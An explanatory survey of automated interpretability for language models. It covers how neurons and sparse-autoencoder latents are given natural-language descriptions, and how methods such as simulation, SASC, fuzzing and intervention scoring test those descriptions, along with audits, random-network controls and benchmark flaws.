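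The unit can be any text module, which is a function that takes text and returns one number. A neuron in a language model has a separate value for each token, so researchers must combine these values, for instance by averaging them, to treat the neuron as a text module. Most of the neurons they describe are in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately.

### What the sentence leaves out

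A description of a unit covers its strong responses and omits its weak ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Leaving out the weak responses may not matter much for understanding the network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that neurons in one recent model exert most of their influence through roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations.

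The description also omits the unit's effect on the output. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total, from which the model finally computes its output:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + a\,w$$

Here $r$ is the running total, known as the residual stream, $a$ is the neuron's activation and $w$ is its fixed vector. A unit description describes when $a$ is large, but the effect of that activation depends on $w$.

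*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the text that activates the neuron would see two unrelated subjects, although the neuron promotes the same word in both cases.

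### Simulating a neuron from its description

Until 2023, researchers mostly wrote unit descriptions by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do both the writing and the checking, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which each token is marked with the neuron's activation, and writes a description of what the neuron responds to.
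2. GPT-4 receives the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation for each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, which is the description's score.

With $a_t$ for the actual activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one and bars for averages, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

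Here are two descriptions of an invented neuron, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from "winning and prizes" | Predicted from "the word 'prize'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| have | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| won | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| prize | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The narrower description misses one of the two words that excite the neuron and still scores 0.80.

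OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. More than 1,000 of the descriptions, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly, that it could not apply a good description, or that no short description of the neuron exists. The project found signs of more than one of these problems. Human-written descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's, and scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores also depended on the model being explained. They were lower for larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain, and they improved when the researchers trained models with a different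 activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output.

A high score shows only that activations predicted from the description correlate with the neuron's real activations on the kind of text used in the test, and the description may fail on unusual text. The score also doesn't show what the neuron is for. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the description would score the same in either case.

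### Testing a description on text written to order

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, introduced a method that needs only a module's inputs and outputs. Singh had also worked on iPrompt, and the new method, Summarize and Score (SASC), has a similar division between proposing and scoring:

1. SASC runs the module on the three-word sequences in a collection of text and finds the 50 with the highest responses.
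2. GPT-3 reads 30 of these, chosen at random, and summarises what they have in common. SASC collects five candidate descriptions.
3. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that have nothing to do with it.
4. SASC runs the module on these sentences and returns the candidate with the highest score.

The score is the difference between the module's average responses to related and unrelated sentences:

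$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

Here $f$ is the module, $\text{Text}^+$ and $\text{Text}^-$ are the related and unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the original collection.

Suppose the top sequences for a module include "won a prize", "claim your reward" and "free gift inside", and that $\sigma_f$ is 0.5. For the candidate "prizes and gifts", the module averages 1.4 on the related sentences and 0.3 on the unrelated ones, so the score is 1.1/0.5 = 2.2. For the candidate "money", the averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so the score is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0. SASC returns "prizes and gifts" because it has the higher score.

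The score shows whether text that fits the description activates the module, but other text may activate it too. If a module responds equally to dogs, cats and horses, the description "dogs" will score about as high as "animals". Under OpenAI's simulation method, "dogs" would score lower if the test passages happened to mention a cat.

#### Modules with known answers

Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial modules, each from a dataset with a known description, such as "related to math". A module returns a high value when an embedding model represents the input text and the description by similar vectors. The researchers checked by hand whether SASC's answer had essentially the same meaning as the description.

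| Condition | SASC | SASC without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences from the module's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| Word sequences from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Heavy noise added to the module's responses | 68% | 46% |

Scoring helped most in the noisy condition. The researchers added noise only while SASC was looking for the top sequences, so the scoring step could reject candidates that resulted from the noise. Two older approaches did far worse than SASC in the easiest condition. A topic model recovered 11% of the answers, and a method that uses gradients to construct inputs that strongly activate the unit recovered 9%.

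Some of SASC's wrong answers were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". Others missed the pattern, such as "language" for "ungrammatical", though three words at a time may be too few to show that a text is ungrammatical. Answers with higher scores were more often correct, so the score gives some indication of which descriptions to trust.

Each of these modules was built to have a single trigger that a short phrase can name. The 88% figure therefore measures how well SASC works when a good description exists, and real units may not have one.

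#### Comparison with human labels

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on real units in BERT, a language model from 2018. An earlier study had split BERT's activations into 1,500 "transformer factors", which resemble an SAE's latents, and its researchers had labelled some of them by hand. Singh and colleagues scored 31 of these labels in the same way as SASC's descriptions. SASC's descriptions scored higher in 61% of cases. Their average score was 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the human labels.

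The comparison is not entirely fair, because SASC chooses its description by the same score that decides the winner. It picks the best of five attempts, while the human label is a single attempt by someone who was not trying to maximise this score. Luck also affects the scores, since each depends on just 20 generated sentences. If all six descriptions of a factor were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, one of SASC's five candidates would score highest five times out of six, so SASC would win 83% of the comparisons without being any better. In practice the candidates differ in quality and often resemble one another, so the advantage is probably smaller, but its size can't be worked out from the 61%.

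The sample is also small. The 61% win rate is 19 wins out of 31, and the chance of a fair coin landing heads at least 19 times in 31 flips is about one in seven.

Some of the human labels are poor instructions for a model that has to write matching sentences. Examples are "repetitive structure detector", where SASC produced "versions or translations", and "Unit exchange with parentheses", where SASC produced "names of places, people, or things", which would fit a lot of ordinary text. Singh and colleagues conclude only that SASC's descriptions can be similar in quality to human ones. Scoring the selected descriptions again on new sentences would remove the part of SASC's advantage that comes from luck. Removing the rest would require telling people how descriptions are scored and giving them five attempts too.

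In another experiment, which did not depend on this score, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the factors and looked at the 25 that mattered most for each task. For sorting news by subject, 96% of SASC's descriptions of these factors were relevant to the task. For instance, SASC described one factor that helped to identify business news as "financial investments". For recognising emotions in tweets, only 35% were relevant, perhaps because the descriptions were wrong or because the classifier relied on factors with no obvious connection to emotion.

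### Units with several unrelated triggers

SASC assumes that a short phrase can describe the unit, but many neurons seem to violate this assumption. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A one-sentence description of such a neuron has to either name one of these triggers or be vague enough to cover them all.

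A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. The directions are nearly at right angles, so the concepts interfere only a little, but each neuron helps represent many of them. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that one does not imply the other. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "prize" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "invoice" by (0.8, −0.6). There is no superposition, because the network has as many neurons as concepts and the directions are at right angles, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

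#### Replacing neurons with latents

The most popular remedy has been to describe the latents of an SAE instead of neurons. In 2023, Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. A human evaluator rated how interpretable each unit was, on a scale up to 14. The median latent got 12, while the median neuron got 0, meaning the evaluator could not form any hypothesis about it.

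However, an SAE reconstructs a model's activations only approximately, and the parts it misses may matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a model's activations are replaced with reconstructions from one of the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Correctly describing every latent would still leave much of such a model unexplained.

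#### Longer descriptions and trained explainers

An explainer can also keep the neuron as the unit and write a description with several parts. NeuronScope, a system from 2026, describes a neuron's different triggers separately. For Anthropic's neuron, the parts might include "academic citations" and "English dialogue". Each extra part can only improve the fit to the examples the explainer has seen, so testing on held-out text matters more for a long list than for a single phrase.

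Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, instead trained a model to write neuron descriptions, and in 2024 applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Transluce's own automated measure, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions its researchers wrote for a sample of neurons. GPT-4 had done worse than people in OpenAI's experiment the year before. Transluce's descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. The description that fails to mention John comes from this collection.

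#### Agents that run experiments

An explainer that sees only the examples that activate a unit most strongly cannot separate triggers that always occur together. If a unit in an image network responds to photographs of dogs on grass, it might be detecting the dogs or the grass. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which MIT researchers introduced in 2024, can test both possibilities. It is a model that understands images and text, with tools to find the images that activate a unit most, generate and edit images, and measure the unit's response. It might remove the grass from one picture and the dog from another, then revise its hypothesis. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts who could run the same kind of experiment.

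Tigges and colleagues at the AI start-up Goodfire have since used agents to describe neurons in Alibaba's language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They also trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They call a group of activations that serve the same computational function a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but a few were truly polysemantic. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

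### The claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, a colleague of theirs at Goodfire, started OpenAI's neuron project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this result and much of the older evidence for polysemanticity were misleading. It claims that most neurons have one main function, which better tools and newer models make visible.

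The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations can have different triggers, so Cammarata counts them as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

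#### Cats, cars and the letter V

The essay also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Cammarata now considers the neuron a detector of V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the negative direction.

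"V shapes" describes the unit better than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts the unit's responses to images that contain neither cats nor cars. Without such predictions, finding one phrase that covers several triggers would be little evidence that the unit has a single job, since some abstract phrase can cover almost any list.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training by extending old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This makes the combination of triggers less arbitrary than superposition would suggest, but it doesn't make the neuron much easier to describe. A description still has to mention both "iy" and "do it yourself", because a reader told only about the first wouldn't expect the second.

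Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts. Leiphone reports that Cammarata tested this by reducing one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the model from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and each covered a broader category than before. One responded to curves and rings, which separate neurons for different angles had previously handled. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, since curves at different angles share an obvious category, unlike academic citations and Korean text.

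#### How well agents' descriptions predict neurons

Tigges and colleagues wrote their study as a technical companion to the essay, and it tests descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model reads a description and decides whether the neuron will activate in a passage. It is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text.
- A model simulates the neuron's strong activations from the description, as in OpenAI's method. The researchers switch the neuron off, put the simulated values in its place and measure how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repairs. If a simulation could repair at most 10 units of damage and this one repairs 7.3, it recovers 73%, which is the result they report.
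- A model uses the description to write new text. This text can activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Repairing damage is the most informative of these tests because it measures whether the simulated values work inside the model. OpenAI's correlation gives activations that the model ignores the same weight as those it uses. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random passages seldom mention Colorado, so a judge could pass with the description "Colorado", which leaves out the tornadoes. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test.

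testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks what texts the Goodfire results are based on. People want to understand a model's internals partly in order to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing descriptions on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. There is precedent for the concern. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study in which the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

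#### How many neurons someone would have to read about

Even if the descriptions are correct, there may be too many of them to use. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that relatively few neurons matter at any moment.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete account of how the largest model processes one token would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of descriptions, although a narrower question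 may involve far fewer.

The same post examines why neurons in models like the one Goodfire used look so selective. That model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In two other models of this type, much of the selectivity came from the router sorting the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is. The claim that 90% of poles have one main job also still has to be tested.

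#### Reactions and related findings

The essay attracted both enthusiasm and scepticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports three critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

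Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer.

Other studies support part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE latents do, and used them to trace how a model computes its output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active latents at a time. Individual neurons had several meanings over a broad range of activations, but their strongest activations could be as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder latents. Neurons were worse at detecting very specific things, such as particular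 pairs of words.

These results agree with the essay about strong activations and show why estimates of polysemanticity differ so much. Researchers who sample only the strongest activations will find far fewer polysemantic neurons than those who also sample weaker ones.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found the opposite for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most, explained the model more completely than individual neurons did, and people found them easier to interpret. This does not refute Cammarata, who attributes the messy neurons of early image models partly to their design, but it means that researchers cannot assume neurons are the right units for every network.

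Superposition may also exist in one part of a model and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that having it everywhere would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. If this is right, single neurons may be good units to describe in MLP layers, while describing the residual stream would still require an SAE or something similar.

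Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time, rather than whether its triggers are related. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neuron for "John" counts as consistent by this standard, though an explainer that saw only its triggers might well call it polysemantic.

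A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons chosen with this information are useful. A Claude agent or a simple search selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were thus accurate enough to find relevant neurons without labelled data, though the study does not separate their contribution from that of the passages and promoted words.

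## Tests of whether a unit description is correct

Suppose a unit activates only on the word "Paris", and an explainer model describes it as responding to "European cities". In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 passages, 10 mention Paris, 40 mention another European city and 950 mention no European city.

| Question | Answer for "European cities" |
|---|---|
| When the description applies, does the unit activate? (precision) | In 10 passages out of 50, or 20% |
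| When the unit activates, does the description apply? (recall) | In 10 passages out of 10, or 100% |
| Does changing the unit change the output as described? | Only an experiment on the model can tell |

The description covers every activation but also predicts 40 that do not occur. A test can easily miss these false predictions. OpenAI's simulation scores used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. In this example, the five passages with strong activations would all mention Paris, and there is an 82% chance that none of the random five would mention another European city. In that case, nothing in the test would contradict the description.

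The third question is separate from the other two because the passages that activate the unit do not show what strengthening it would do. The model might write about cities all over Europe, only about Paris, or about neither.

### Five cheaper scores

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when an SAE has more than 100,000 latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five other scores. Four of them measure how well a description separates passages that activate a latent from passages that do not.

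In detection, a language model reads the description and five whole passages at a time, and decides whether each passage fits the description. In the main experiments, each latent had 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. For the Paris unit, about 4 of 100 random non-activating passages would mention another European city. The language model would therefore classify 98% of the passages correctly, even though the description is wrong four out of five times when it applies.

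Fuzzing tests a description against individual words. The language model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens activate the latent in activating passages but not in the others.

Surprisal scoring uses the probability that a language model assigns to a passage. The model reads the passage $x$ once after the description $z$ and once after a neutral phrase $\tilde z$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference shows how much the description helped:

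$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

A good description should help more with activating passages than with non-activating ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger difference than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model turns the query and the passages into vectors, and the score is again an AUROC, based on how similar each passage's vector is to the query's.

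Paulo and colleagues compared these scores on 800 descriptions of latents in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also had people rate 81 descriptions. The costs are for 100 passages per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B doing the first three tasks.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
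| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | No estimate | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The $3,600 cost applies only if the researcher can read the model's token probabilities. Simulating one token at a time costs $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal agree well with each other (0.79) but not with simulation. Disagreements over individual descriptions show what each score ignores. One description, of a latent that responds to web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing model only had to recognise that the marked text belonged to a link, while the simulating model had to identify which part of the link activated the latent. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to further information,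 scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It fitted the marked verbs but was too vague to show which passages would activate the latent.

The choice of score can change whether one explainer looks better than another. Human-written descriptions and those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same median fuzzing score, 0.75, but the human ones scored higher on simulation, 0.36 to 0.30.

Testing only on strong activations hides another kind of error. When an explainer was given the strongest examples for one latent, it described the latent as responding to buffers that separate or protect things. The latent also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, but the explainer included these only when it was given examples from the whole range of activations. The broader description scored 0.95 on fuzzing, and the narrower one scored 0.80.

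#### Scoring the effect of an intervention

The fifth method, intervention scoring, addresses the third question. The subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. Another language model then measures how much more probable the description becomes after it has read the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

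A very strong intervention could force the model to repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Adjusting the intervention on each latent to that level requires running the subject model repeatedly, and they do not report a cost for this score.

One latent made the model write words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across latents, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A latent with a poor fuzzing score may therefore have an effect that is easy to describe.

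### An audit of high-scoring neuron descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested how reliable the best of OpenAI's descriptions were. They randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron activated. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed unsuitable ones.

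Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For instance, a neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The F1 score averaged 0.56, and it was zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

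Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random passages will include it about 0.5% of the time. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score on the simulation test, although one of its two predictions is wrong.

The second part of the audit tested causal effect. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers tried this with numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their descriptions and scores. On most tasks, the chosen neurons changed the answer no more often than random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing the neurons whose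 activations best tracked the relevant words worked far better. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

#### Replies to the audit

The audit may have been too strict about weak activations, since it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's score concerned a neuron's strongest responses. This could explain some of the false negatives, but not the false positives, where the text fitted the description and the neuron did not activate at all.

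A short phrase cannot score well as a description of a neuron with several triggers. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split the behaviour of neurons in three newer models into separate meanings and found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 per neuron, depending on the model and layer. An agent then revised each description over several rounds, using the description's score as feedback, which raised the correlation with the real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. Because the agent sees the scores, the final descriptions need to be tested on fresh text.

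Researchers can describe SAE latents instead of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found that random latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly more interpretable than random neurons, and more specific in what activated them. For Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for the latents of a large SAE. Neurons scored 0.62, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active on each token.

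Neither result came from a search for false positives like the audit's, so latents might have the same problem to a lesser degree. Huang and colleagues take the causal result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit. They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

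### Descriptions based on a unit's output

The failed causal test is less surprising given that the explainer saw only text that activated the neuron. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead gave the explainer evidence about a unit's effect, in two ways.

The first, VocabProj, uses the unit's own vector $v$, the direction in which the unit changes the model's activations. The subject model ends every computation by turning its activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. VocabProj applies the same final step to the vector alone:

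$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores, and LayerNorm rescales the vector first. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the unit promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. The explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description.

The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, then runs it again with the unit fixed at a high value. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores changed most. Both methods take far less computation than searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the unit.

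The researchers tried these methods on about 12,000 neurons and latents from four models. They used two tests:

- For the input test, a pass-or-fail version of SASC's score, five sentences written to fit the description must activate the unit more, on average, than five neutral ones.
- For the output test, the subject model writes text with the unit strengthened, and again with each of two random other units strengthened. A judge model reads the description and picks the matching text, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

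Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on output did better on the output test, often by wide margins that reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

One latent activates on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Both kinds of evidence are needed to identify the phrases it represents, such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that together gave a fuller meaning. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13, the two had no clear connection.

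Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of latents looked "dead" because nothing in a standard collection of text activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that such latents promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token.

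However, the two tests are easy to pass. "European cities" would pass the input test for the Paris unit if only one of the five sentences mentioned Paris. In the output test, the alternatives come from random units, so a description only has to be closer to the right text than to two unrelated ones. The researchers also found the output test noisy. Since both methods describe a unit by tokens, they may work poorly for units that track other properties, such as position in a sentence.

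### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high scores show that a network has learned something. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training began. In others, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without changing the vectors that represent the input tokens.

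Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell close to chance in a further control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

A random network can produce such results because it still handles the same word in a consistent way. An SAE can then find a latent that activates on one particular word, and the explainer can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens:

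$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "return" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, entropy rose from early to late layers, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

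The result does not show that the descriptions are wrong. "The word 'return'" may accurately describe a latent in a random network. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot prove that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing. They recommend routine comparison with random networks.

The similarity was weaker in the smallest models, where trained networks scored higher than random ones. Earlier work by Anthropic had also found a clear difference in models with a single layer. The study tested only one family of models.

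Paulo and colleagues ran a different control, a random SAE attached to a trained model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the trained SAE, which suggests that scores do fall when the latents themselves are arbitrary. However, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which SAEs with random directions scored close to trained ones.

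### Benchmarks in 2026

Researchers who design SAEs often use such scores to decide which design is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and computed the SAEBench description score five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839 and varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be larger than the variation between seeds.

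Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. The description score could not reliably distinguish differences between the variants from random differences between training runs. Chanin also could not check whether a higher score means a better SAE, because the audit used artificial data with known answers for such checks, and that data contains no language to describe.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied four choices that researchers often treat as details: the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the description. These choices affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. Even rewording a description without changing its meaning can therefore change its score, and a comparison of two SAEs is hard to interpret unless everything else is the same.

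#### Good scores without reading the description

In December 2026, Chen found a more basic flaw in the fuzzing tests whose results are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that also stores descriptions of units. The software that builds these tests usually marks more tokens in non-activating passages than in activating ones. In an activating passage, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in an average activating passage.

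For 500 latents in GPT-2, the activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6, so someone could do well on the tests by counting marks. In one test, every activating passage had one mark and every other passage had two, so counting classified all 25 passages correctly. Across all the tests, a counting rule that was told the number of marks in the non-activating passages had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models, which read the descriptions.

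OpenAI's simulation data contains a similar clue, because the file for each neuron lists the five passages with the strongest activations first. Predicting a high value for every token in those five passages gave an average correlation of 0.23 with the true activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this clue.

The language models in the fuzzing tests may not have counted marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule dropped to chance, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also did not find that the clues had changed which units or SAEs scored higher. The study does undermine the use of a single figure as proof, because an accuracy of 84% looks high but is lower than the 97% achieved by counting marks.

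### What a sound test needs

Chen proposes a minimum standard. Let $e$ be the description, $\tilde e$ a description that belongs to another unit, and $S_G$ the best score of any rule that ignores the description, such as counting marks. A score is evidence about the description only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_G$$

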